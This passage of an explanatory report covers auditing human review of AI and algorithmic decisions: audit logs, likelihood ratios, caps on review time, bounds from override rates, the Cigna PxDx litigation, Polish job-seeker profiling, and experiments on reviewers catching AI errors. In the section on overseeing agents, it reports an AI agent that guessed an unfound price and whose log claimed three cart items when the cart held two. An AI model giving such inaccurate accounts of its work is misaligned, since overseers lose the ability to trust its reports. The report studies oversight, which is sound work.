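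Finally, an approval doesn't show whether the caseworker could have rejected the recommendation. The same entry could appear if the caseworker was free to reject it and agreed with it, if the reject button was disabled, if rejection needed a supervisor's permission, or if the refusal letter had already gone out. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs the fields that record the options on the screen, the caseworker's delegated powers and the status of the decision at 10:42.

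### What has to be captured when the output is shown

An auditor can recover some of these facts from other systems. Personnel files may contain the delegation, and the mailing system may record when the letter was sent. Other facts are lost unless the software saves them when it displays the output.

The clearest example is what the screen showed, including the score, any warnings, and whether the caseworker had to scroll to find them. If the agency has kept the input data and the old software, it may be able to reproduce the recommendation, but not necessarily the page, because a later update may have moved the warning or changed the colour of the score. What the case file contained at sign-off is also easy to lose. If the tenant uploaded more payslips on 13 March, an auditor who opens the file a year later will see documents that the caseworker could not have seen.

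The model version belongs in the same group when another company runs the model. Clinicians at NYU Langone could not see exactly which version had written a summary, so they could not have told an auditor even if they remembered everything on their screens. The software company's documentation indicated only that the version was consistent with GPT-4-turbo. The provider may have its own release records, but the agency can't count on getting them.

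At the benefits agency, later paperwork can partly establish whether intervention was possible, although Royce Priem argues in the forum thread that it cannot. If the mailing system sent the refusal at 14:00 and the two systems' clocks agreed, the decision was probably still open at 10:42. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether the reject button worked that morning.

In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, which compared a language model with intensive care specialists, researchers captured this information by saving every prompt and response as a PDF. They also took a screenshot of the model's name and the computer's clock at the start of each session. Doing this by hand would be laborious for 10,000 benefit decisions, but software could save the same information automatically.

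Storing every screen would also mean storing a lot of personal data. An agency could instead keep a hash of each screen, a short code computed from the stored file. The code changes if the file changes, and it does not reveal the file's contents. An auditor can use the hash to check whether a surviving copy of the screen is the original, but not to restore a lost one. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes log entries that combine hashed patient data with the time, user, session, query, sources retrieved, the system's reasoning steps and the number of the final output. These entries record the software's activity thoroughly, but a typical entry has no field for what the clinician then decided.

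### How much the click is worth

The weight of a record depends on how much more often it appears under one explanation than under another. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the record if the review was careful ÷ probability of the record if it was careless

The auditor starts with some odds that a review was careful and multiplies them by the ratio, so a ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If careful and careless caseworkers both always click "approve", both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after ten thousand such clicks. If careful caseworkers reject one recommendation in ten and careless ones reject none, an approval has a ratio of 0.9 and is very slight evidence of carelessness.

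The same click can be strong evidence on a different question, such as whether anyone handled the case at all. If the software cannot generate approvals by itself, an approval is very unlikely unless a person was involved.

A record of whether a caseworker opened the evidence can be much more informative than a sign-off alone. Suppose half of 100 approvals are careful. Careful caseworkers open the payslips on screen in 90% of their cases and use paper in the rest, while careless ones open them in 20%, perhaps out of habit.

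| | Careful reviews | Careless reviews | Share careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips opened | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Payslips not opened | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| All approvals | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The likelihood ratio for an opened file is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability of a careful review from 50% to 82%. The ratio for an unopened file is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or one eighth. If the auditor had good reason to think that only 20% of reviews were careful, rather than 50%, an opened file would raise the probability to just 53%.

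These figures are invented, and real ones could change quickly. If the agency redesigned its software so that the payslips opened automatically with each case, every review would have an opening event and the ratio would fall to 1. The ratio could also fall if caseworkers learned that managers were counting openings. If careless caseworkers then opened the file in 80% of cases, the ratio would be only about 1.1.

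Multiplying the ratios for two records can overstate the evidence when one record implies the other. Suppose 60% of careful reviews and 5% of careless ones include a note that cites a figure from the payslips, a ratio of 12. If everyone who writes such a note has first opened the payslips on screen, the two records together are exactly as common as the note alone. The combined ratio is therefore still 12, not the 54 that comes from multiplying 12 by the 4.5 for opening the file.

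### What research on hospital logs found

Replacing invented rates with real ones requires watching people work and comparing what they do with the log. Hospitals are a good place to do this because certified electronic record systems in the United States must keep an audit log of who views, edits or prints a patient's record.

Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, sent observers to 101 patient visits with nine primary care doctors at three clinics in California. The observers recorded the times of events such as check-in and the doctor's log-in, and the researchers compared these with times derived from the log. On average, the two differed by a minute or less. For the doctor's log-in, the mean difference was 0.2 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, so individual times could be off by several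 minutes.

The observers noted the doctor's log-in for 76 of the 101 visits and the log-off for 72, but the researchers could find every computer-based event in the log. The log did not record when the doctor entered or left the room. Doctors often talked to the patient before logging in, for an average of 2.6 minutes according to one part of the paper and 4.6 according to another. Differences between doctors accounted for 62% of the variation in this interval. To estimate when a doctor had entered the room, the researchers had to use a random value drawn from the observed intervals.

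The close agreement probably overstates the method's accuracy. Where the log and the observers disagreed widely, the researchers went back to the log, chose the activity closest to the observed time and adjusted their algorithm to match. They later ran it on 7,474 other visits, but compared it with direct observation only on the original 101. Even at face value, the study supports using a log only to establish when a doctor was at the computer, because it did not test how carefully the doctor read.

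Few other researchers had made such a check. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) found that only eight of 102 articles published between July 2019 and December 2021 reported validating their measures. Several of the eight relied on self-reported hours or computer use, and one used screen recordings. A software company had also compared its measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians, but had not published the results.

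Anyone auditing a benefits office would recognize the limits described in these articles. The researchers acknowledged in 22 of them that logs miss work done outside the record system, such as conversations, and in 13 that the log might lack the detail needed to follow complex work. In 17 they warned that their measures might undercount activity, for example when someone reads without clicking, and in six they suspected overcounting. In 15 they wanted interviews or other qualitative methods to find out why people had acted as they did.

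Measured review time depends partly on how researchers treat pauses. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* counted gaps of up to five minutes between logged actions as time at work in the system. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* used a software company's measure that stops counting after five seconds without a click, keystroke or mouse movement. If a caseworker studied a payslip for four minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard, the first rule would count all four minutes and the second about five seconds. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* excluded everything after the last keystroke from editing time, so a silent final read before signing did not count. An auditor needs to know which rule produced a figure before drawing conclusions from speed.

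In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* (Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026), observers checked 1,217 timestamps that nurses entered by hand during operations at a children's hospital, such as the time of the first incision. About 17% were wrong by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% when the nurse made the entry at once, 27% after a delay of one to ten minutes, and 38% after more than twenty minutes.

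These results allow a rough likelihood ratio from real data. About half of the entries were late, which implies that nurses had entered about 58% of the accurate times at once but only about 4% of the inaccurate ones. A prompt entry is therefore good evidence that the time is accurate, because prompt entries are roughly 15 times as common when the time is right. A late entry is only weak evidence of an inaccurate time, since late entries are just a little more than twice as common when the time is wrong. An automatic timestamp on a click avoids this kind of error, but many offices have staff fill in a review date on a form. If the software also stores when they filled it in, an auditor can measure the delay.

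A log pattern can also indicate something more specific than time. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* describes how to test whether a clinician retracting an order and entering it again indicates a mistake. A benefits agency could test the opening of payslips in the same way, by observing a sample of reviews and counting how often careful and careless caseworkers open them. The measured rates would replace the guesses in the table above.

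### How financial auditors test a review

Financial auditors have long had to judge reviews they did not see. They call these reviews management review controls, and one example is a branch manager's monthly comparison of expenses with forecasts. In response to poor auditing, PCAOB staff issued guidance that treats a signature as weak evidence. Inspectors had found that in 46 of 309 audits (15%), the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. Among other faults, they often cited insufficient testing of management reviews.

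Under the guidance, auditors first work out whether the review, as designed, could catch a serious error if a competent person carried it out as prescribed. This depends largely on how precise the review is. A manager who compares revenue for each branch is more likely to notice a problem than one who looks only at the company's total, and a manager who investigates small differences will catch more than one who waits for large ones. For the benefits agency, requiring a caseworker to check each month's payslip is more precise than requiring them to check whether the annual income looks plausible. If the procedure could not have exposed a one-off payment, the auditor would know the review was weak without looking at any sign-offs.

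The auditor then selects some of the reviews and obtains evidence of the steps the manager took to find and investigate differences, what the manager concluded, and whether anyone corrected the errors. In the guidance's example, the auditor also reads summaries of meetings at which branch managers explained the differences to the chief financial officer, or attends the meetings. The auditor should do more testing when more could go wrong.

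Auditors must also test the information behind the review. If a manager relies on a software-generated report, the auditor needs evidence that the report was complete and accurate. Some firms had not even checked the queries that extracted the data. Similarly, a caseworker may carefully compare the payslips with an income figure that the system took from another person's tax record, or work from a list that left out some of the tenant's documents.

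The guidance explains existing standards and is not binding. The main standard behind it, then called Auditing Standard No. 5, appears as AS 2201 in the Federal Register (2025). Its approach suits benefit decisions well in principle, but there may be less evidence. A manager who investigates a large difference has to question colleagues, so the review tends to leave emails and explanations behind. A caseworker who agrees with a recommendation may have no reason to contact anyone. An auditor can repeat the comparison for case 2291 and see whether a careful caseworker would have noticed the one-off payment, but that would not show whether user 0417 made the comparison.

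## What can review times and override rates show?

Auditors can use almost any audit log to compute how long reviewers took and how often they rejected or changed the system's recommendations. Both figures are better evidence of bad review than of good review. If reviewers had too little time, they left most of the files unread, and if they overrode too few recommendations, they let most of the errors through. But a reviewer with plenty of time may waste it, and one who overrides often may be overriding the wrong cases.

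### Capping the time per case

Suppose user 0417 approved three cases at 10:42:05, 10:42:14 and 10:42:26. If this caseworker finishes each case before starting the next, they spent at most 9 seconds on the second case and 12 on the third. They may have spent less if they did something else between approvals. These upper limits still hold if log entries are missing, but they may be higher than they would be with a complete log. For example, if the log had lost another approval at 10:42:20, the auditor would calculate a limit of 12 seconds for the third case instead of 6.

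Caseworkers don't always work one case at a time, however. Someone might read twenty files during the morning and approve them all in the minute before lunch. The gaps would look damning even if the reviews were excellent. An auditor can get round this by ignoring individual timings and counting hours instead:

average time per case ≤ total hours available for review ÷ number of decisions

Caseworkers cannot have spent more hours reading files than they worked, so dividing their total hours by the number of decisions gives an upper limit on the average review time per decision. The hours can come from payroll records or rosters, and the number of decisions from the letters the agency sent. This calculation doesn't need timestamps, so it still works when they are missing from the log.

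If the benefits agency's caseworkers had 1,500 hours for reviewing in the year, they could have spent at most 9 minutes on average on each of the 10,000 decisions. The agency could claim an average of about 11 minutes for the 8,200 decisions with a sign-off only if it conceded that nobody spent any time on the other 1,800.

An average of 9 minutes might mean that reviewers spent an hour on some tenants' cases and no time on others. The auditor can still calculate the maximum number of cases that could have had a proper review. If a proper review takes at least 15 minutes, 1,500 hours is enough for at most 6,000 of the 10,000 cases, so at least 4,000 did not get one.

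The 15-minute figure is the weak point because the time a review needs varies with the question. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests in its consultation draft that reviewers go through the process several times, with artificial data if necessary, to estimate how long they typically need. For this calculation, however, the auditor should use the shortest time in which a competent caseworker could do the job, because a typical time would count fast but careful reviewers as failures.

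### The Cigna figures

The best-known dispute about review times concerns PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. It compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two do not match Cigna's criteria. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong investigated it for the news organisation ProPublica in March 2023, and patients sued a few months later.

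Citing that investigation, the patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It also alleges that the doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending one minute on each request would have taken 5,000 hours, about as much as sixteen doctors work full time in two months.

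The 100-hour figure is derived from the reported average of 1.2 seconds, so it is no more reliable than that average. If the timing covered only sign-off, it would leave out any reading the doctors had done beforehand.

The suit also alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health*, which allows a check that does not depend on the timing. A doctor who spent 160 hours that month on nothing else would have had at most 9.6 seconds for each claim. Even a doctor who worked day and night for 31 days would have had less than 45 seconds. If opening and reading a file takes at least a minute, a doctor could have read at most 9,600 of the 60,000 files in 160 hours.

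The true time may have been far below that ceiling. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats what a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." At that pace, 60,000 denials would take three hours and twenty minutes.

Cigna disputes this account, telling ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the company had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Rucker and colleagues reported that Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna argued in court that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

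An auditor with access to Cigna's records could test much of this by establishing which claims went through PxDx, which files the doctors opened, and whether anyone else had examined the claims first. If nurses had, the calculation should include their hours too. But if the count of 60,000 is right and the doctor worked alone, the doctor did not have time to read each claim individually, whatever the system's purpose.

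### What the court has decided so far

Calculating review times cannot settle whether Cigna owed its members an individual reading, because that is a legal question. California's law on clinician review took effect in 2025, well after these denials, so the case depends largely on Cigna's health plans, which required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the algorithm.

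In March 2025, District Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument, which he described as saying that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He found that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He therefore let some of the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the plan's members. He also let some pursue claims under California's unfair competition law.

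Drozd dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he let them amend their complaint. He also dismissed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, whose cases, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated. Auditors can face the same problem, because figures about a system's speed are not evidence about a particular person's case until a record connects that case to the system.

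None of this is a finding that Cigna's doctors failed to read files. Courthouse News explains that a judge at this stage considers only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim.

The 1.2 seconds and the 60,000 denials were still allegations when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026. The parties were still gathering evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, some of its witnesses had testified, and two named plaintiffs remained. The parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their brief seeking a class action on behalf of other members. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A related class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

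### When a quick approval is reasonable

Some cases need only a few seconds of review. If a tenant earns three times the income limit and the payslips match the tax data, a caseworker has little to consider, and an agency that required ten minutes for every such file would waste public money.

An auditor can test this defence by sorting the cases by difficulty before looking at the times. They should sort by facts that existed before the review, such as whether the payslips match the income figure in the system. If caseworkers spend twenty seconds on files that match and six minutes on files that don't, the short times look like good judgement. If they spend twenty seconds on both, the defence fails, at least for the difficult files.

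A case can also look easy because the system has made a mistake. The system counted the tenant's one-off payment as monthly income, so the refusal seems obvious until someone opens the payslips. Reviewing even an easy case should therefore take at least as long as checking the fact on which the recommendation depends.

Caseworkers may read a file on paper or in another program before they open the approval screen, so short gaps between clicks don't prove that they skipped the reading. Dividing total working hours by total decisions avoids this problem, because those hours include the earlier reading. The auditor must count the hours of everyone who contributed, including a junior colleague who prepared the file.

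### What a low override rate can rule out

The override rate says nothing about how reviewers spent their time, but it can limit how many errors they caught. The calculation needs four quantities:

- r is the override rate, measured across all AI outputs.
- e is the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- h is the catch rate, measured across the wrong outputs only.
- f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override.

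Every override falls on either a wrong output or a correct one. Overrides of wrong outputs make up e × h of all cases, and overrides of correct outputs make up (1 − e) × f. Together they give the override rate:

r = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Since f cannot be negative, e × h cannot be larger than r. Dividing by e gives the most that reviewers can have caught:

h ≤ r ÷ e

Suppose 500 (5%) of the benefits agency's 10,000 recommendations are wrong and caseworkers override 30 (0.3%). Even if every override corrected an error, caseworkers caught only 6% of the errors, and 470 tenants received a wrong decision. The auditor can conclude this without knowing which overrides were right.

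The calculation requires e and r to describe the same cases. If the agency knows the override rate only for the 8,200 decisions with a sign-off, the auditor needs the error rate for those decisions, and the bound applies only to them. The log must also record rejections as reliably as approvals. If the software saves only approvals, the recorded override rate will be zero however many errors the caseworkers catch.

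### Why a normal override rate proves little

An agency whose system is wrong 5% of the time might be pleased to find that its caseworkers override 5% of the recommendations. But the matching percentages don't mean that the caseworkers overrode the right ones. Three offices could each handle 10,000 cases, with 500 errors and 500 overrides, and perform very differently:

| | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Catch rate (h) | Wrongful override rate (f) |
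|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.5% |
| Office B | 250 | 250 | 50% | 2.6% |
| Office C | 25 | 475 | 5% | 5% |

Office C's results are what one would expect if its caseworkers rejected every twentieth case without reading any. Its override rate is the same as Office A's, and the formula allows any catch rate from 0% to 100%.

To distinguish the offices, the auditor can re-examine a sample of the overrides and estimate the share that corrected real errors. If that share is p, the catch rate is p × r ÷ e. In Office A, p is 90%, and in Office C it is 5%. This takes less work than re-examining every case, because overrides are usually a small part of the caseload. The estimated catch rate still depends on e.

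### Where the error rate comes from

With an override rate of 0.3%, the cap on the catch rate is 3% if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, 6% if it is wrong in 5%, and 30% if it is wrong in 1%. If only 0.3% of outputs are wrong, the cap is 100%, so the override rate doesn't rule out any catch rate. A low override rate may just mean that the AI is rarely wrong. An auditor who has only a range for the AI's error rate, e, can get a safe cap by using the lowest plausible value.

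The best way to estimate e is to draw a random sample of the AI's original outputs and have competent people decide those cases from scratch. If they find 10 errors in 200 outputs, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. Using the lower end, the auditor can claim only that the caseworkers caught at most about 12% of the errors, rather than 6%, but that would still be a serious finding.

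Other sources of e are easier to get but less reliable. A supplier may have tested the system on people quite unlike the agency's tenants. Final decisions can't replace the original outputs, because reviewers have already corrected any errors they caught.

Appeals are especially misleading. Axios reports that Cigna's customers overturned around 80% of the denials they appealed. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%, citing figures for American marketplace insurance plans. If both numbers applied to 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 16, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overturn rate for the rest would almost certainly be below 80%, but we can't tell from the appeals how far below.

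### Why Polish counsellors rarely overrode the system

The Polish employment offices' system provides a real override rate to compare with these invented ones. It assigned each job seeker to one of three categories of support, called profiles, based on eight answers the software took from existing records and another sixteen that a counsellor filled in during an interview.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The figure comes from a 2015 ministry letter, so it covers only the system's early period. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half had found the override function, but hardly anyone used it often.

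Besides the warnings from the handbook and the trainer, the software showed counsellors a message, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes. They also had to type a justification for each change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite this requirement as one reason for the counsellors' reluctance, because it took time and could expose them to ministerial checks.

The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. The counsellors were under both time pressure and ministerial scrutiny, so the override rate alone cannot show how much each contributed.

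If one profile in ten had been wrong, an override rate of 0.58% would mean that recorded corrections fixed at most 5.8% of the errors. The actual error rate is unknown. Unemployed people could not appeal against their profiles, so the auditor would lack even the weak evidence that appeals provide.

### Corrections that leave no override

The Polish counsellors could also influence the result less visibly, by choosing which answers to enter into the computer. The question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 answers, but not homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or "lack of job search skills and self-presentation", depending on what the counsellor thought the underlying problem was. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. That profile excluded people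 from most forms of support, so a counsellor's intervention did not necessarily help them.

A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), also found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm although they were critical of it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

Workarounds like these can make the cap on the catch rate wrong. Suppose a caseworker notices the tenant's one-off payment, corrects the income figure and runs the calculation again. The system now recommends support, and the caseworker clicks "approve". The caseworker has caught the error, but the log contains only an agreement. If u is the share of all cases in which reviewers fix a wrong output in this way, the bound becomes:

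h ≤ (r + u) ÷ e

If a system errs in 5% of cases and reviewers override it in 0.3%, overrides can have corrected at most 6% of its errors. Hidden corrections in another 1% of cases would raise that maximum to 26%. To count these corrections, the auditor needs a log that keeps the original recommendation, every later one, and the changes to the data in between. Without such a log, a low override rate limits only the share of errors that reviewers could have corrected openly.

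### Watching the reviewers

An auditor's monitoring can also discourage overrides, as the Polish warnings did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a chilling effect and says organisations can help prevent it by how they carry out and explain the monitoring. An auditor who publishes each caseworker's override rate may find fewer overrides the following year, and some caseworkers may be using workarounds instead.

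It makes no difference to the tenant whether the caseworker missed an error or was afraid to correct it, and the formula does not distinguish between them, but the two problems need different remedies. Training may help a caseworker who overlooks one-off payments, but it will do little for one who notices them and expects trouble for saying so. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits that lead people to rely too much on machines. Its study of the Polish system identifies four kinds of influence on oversight, related to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. An auditor could find out which problem an agency has by interviewing caseworkers in confidence, or by comparing override rates before and after the agency began to demand written reasons.

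Targets create a different problem, because caseworkers can meet them without reviewing cases carefully. If managers expect caseworkers to override 5% of recommendations, they can reject every twentieth one, as in Office C, which harms the people whose correct decisions are overturned. If the rule is at least two minutes per case, a caseworker can open the file and wait without reading it.

Something similar happened in Poland with another measure. The reform that introduced the profiles also paid employment offices extra for good results. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about advising staff to offer training to motivated clients who were likely to succeed, because that would improve the office's figures and earn bonuses. An office could therefore improve its figures without doing more for the people who found it hardest to get work.

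Total hours divided by total decisions is harder to manipulate than individual review times, because the hours come from payroll and the decisions are counted from outgoing letters, although an agency could still record other work as reviewing. Manipulating individual times sometimes leaves a pattern. If the minimum is two minutes and a large share of reviews last between 2:00 and 2:05, caseworkers are probably timing their reviews to meet the minimum.

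## How often do people who review AI outputs catch the errors?

A caseworker can open every payslip, spend six minutes on the file and still approve a wrong refusal. Evidence that someone looked at a case shows only that they had a chance to notice the error. To find out how often reviewers notice errors, researchers run experiments in which they know which outputs are wrong and count how many of these the reviewers miss.

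People can review AI outputs and still miss many of the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

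When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones, even though they had all examined the images. The catch rates may have been somewhat higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong rating and then choose another wrong one. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they perform with a product in use.

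### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial of what happens when an apparently reliable system begins to fail. With the help of an AI, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians.

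The researchers told the participants that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in earlier tests, but they had edited its answers by hand to control how many were wrong. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

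Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they classified the sound. The other half had to record their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, because it forces people to think about the case for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues predicted that it would help participants catch errors.

Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one wrong answer. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who worked without it. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there and missed 42%.

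Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Among those who judged first, confidence in their initial answers began to fall before trust in the AI did, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

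Judging first did not improve performance. In the last block, participants who judged first caught 52% of the wrong answers, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 27 percentage points. The gap could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that judging first does harm.

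Auditors may treat an independent first judgement as a sign of good review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, lists it among the conditions of effective oversight. In the heart-sound trial, some participants must have recorded the right answer and then changed it to match the AI. A log of their reviews would contain an independent judgement and a considered final decision, even though almost half of the wrong answers in the last block would have passed review.

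The trial took place in a laboratory, without patients or other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one introduced two faults at once, so nobody can tell which had more effect. A real malfunction might be subtler than an AI that is always wrong, and tired, busy physicians might find it even harder to notice.

### Checking what an AI agent did

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so its reviewer may have to check the steps as well as the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a trace, a running record of its actions with screenshots.

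In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. An auditor who relied on the same log would have made the same mistake.

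The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the designs, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

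For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace and compared it with the original display. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each version. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the new interface, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. Participants who correctly identified an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original, but the 95% confidence interval for this effect includes zero. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the original.

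The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The new display seems to have made people faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

Even this catch rate of 54% may be higher than in everyday use. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the browser to do the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in ordinary life.

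Explanations can also make reviewers worse at catching errors. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

### When human review helps

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: people working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound trial, participants did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone. Which standard matters depends on the alternative. If the benefits agency would otherwise send out the system's recommendations unchecked, even caseworkers who miss half the errors may be worth having. If the agency introduced the system to assist caseworkers who used to decide alone, it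 should also find out whether they now make more mistakes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which people working with AI agents outperformed the agents alone. But they also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Reviewers' average performance can improve even when they catch few of the AI's errors. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an AI assistant for pathologists raised their overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. An agency that measured only the overall accuracy of its decisions could notice such a problem too late, because most recommendations are right and easy to confirm.

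Reviewers may also fail to correct unfair outputs. In a 2025 study described by the EDPS, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better evidence on the screen would probably not have changed this, because the problem was their goals.

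How reviewers divide their attention may also matter. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked the marks an AI had given to students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases. Ghanem similarly predicts that, when there are many decisions, carefully auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one, but offers this as a hypothesis to test.

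### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to reject

A reviewer who approves a wrong output may have missed the error, or had doubts but hesitated to reject the output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, measures these two problems separately. In this theory, the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each output looks and rejects the output if that impression passes a personal threshold. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look suspicious.

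To separate ability from threshold, an auditor needs both the catch rate (h) and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects (f). The measure of ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. A second measure, c, describes the threshold, and a higher value means that the reviewer is more reluctant to reject:

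c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (h) | 84% | 50% |
| Wrongful rejection rate (f) | 16% | 2.3% |
| Errors caught | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 151 of 950 | 22 of 950 |
| Ability (d′) | 2 | 2 |
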